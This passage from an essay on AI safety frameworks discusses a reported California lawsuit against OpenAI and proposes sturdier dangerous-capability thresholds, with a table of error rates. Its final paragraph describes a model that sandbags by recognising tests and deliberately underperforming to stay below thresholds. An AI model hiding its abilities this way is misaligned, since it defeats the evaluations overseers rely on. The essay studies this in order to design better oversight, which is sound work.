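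Companies can also keep their stricter promises out of the document that the law covers. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This doesn't necessarily keep a company out of court. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which aren't specific to AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

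IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. The order could matter far more than the fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

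It is hard to tell whether such laws have already made promises vaguer. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause within two months of SB 53 taking effect, but gave reasons other than the law. SaferAI had found most frameworks vague in 2025, before the law applied. Legislators can reduce the problem by prescribing some of what frameworks must contain. The EU code, for example, requires developers to define measurable risk tiers. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing. A company can't weaken a requirement like that by rewriting its own framework.

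### The 50 per cent threshold, rewritten

Suppose a company has promised: "If our model succeeds at 50 or more of our 100 dangerous tasks, we will not release it without adequate safeguards." A sturdier version would have these terms:

1. Before the test, an outside tester records a protocol that fixes the version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts and the way to count cheating.
2. The tester draws 100 tasks from a secret pool. If the model succeeds at 38 or more, or the tester cannot complete the test, the company starts preparing safeguards and the tester runs 400 new tasks.
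3. If the model succeeds at 42 per cent or more of those, the company limits it to vetted users. At 60 per cent, it also stops all internal use except work on the safeguards.
4. A real incident in which the model carries out such a task has the same effect as a score of 42 per cent on the larger test.
5. The company may lift these limits only after outsiders have spent two weeks trying and failing to defeat the safeguards, and the tester has published the result. A lower score on a repeat test is not enough.
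6. Any change that weakens these terms takes effect six months after the company publishes it.

The lines are well below 50 because they have to allow for bias as well as noise. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no small team can draw out everything the public will later get a model to do, so thresholds should leave room for what the team misses. The table compares several pairs of lines. The dangerous model has a true level of 55 per cent, weak elicitation lowers its expected score by 8 points, and the harmless model is at 40 per cent with full elicitation.

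| Rule | Dangerous model missed, full elicitation | Dangerous model missed, weak elicitation | Harmless model restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, line at 50 | 16% | 73% | 2% |
| Two tests, lines at 42 and 46 | 0.5% | 45% | 0.2% |
| Two tests, lines at 38 and 42 | Under 0.1% | 6% | 14% |
| Two tests, lines at 34 and 38 | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 70% |

Lines at 42 and 46 handle noise well but let through nearly half of the weakly elicited dangerous models. Lowering both by another 4 points cuts that share to 6 per cent but restricts one harmless model in seven. Lowering them by 8 would restrict most harmless models. Beyond a certain point, it makes more sense to pay for better elicitation than to keep lowering the lines.

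The company still chooses the tester and supplies the model, so it could hand over a weaker version or pick a tester who wants other work from it. Mowshowitz argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that people determined to game a rule will always find a way, and that rules therefore need a strong safety culture behind them. The six-month delay would also have to be required by law or contract, or the company could delete the clause.

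The hardest weakness to fix is that a model can hide its ability. The model in the earlier example succeeds at 70 per cent of tasks when it tries and 30 per cent when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine-tenths of the tasks as tests instead of half, its expected score is 34, below the first line. An honest tester with secret tasks and a fixed protocol would probably clear the model, and the fourth term would apply only after the model had done outside the test what it avoided doing in it.
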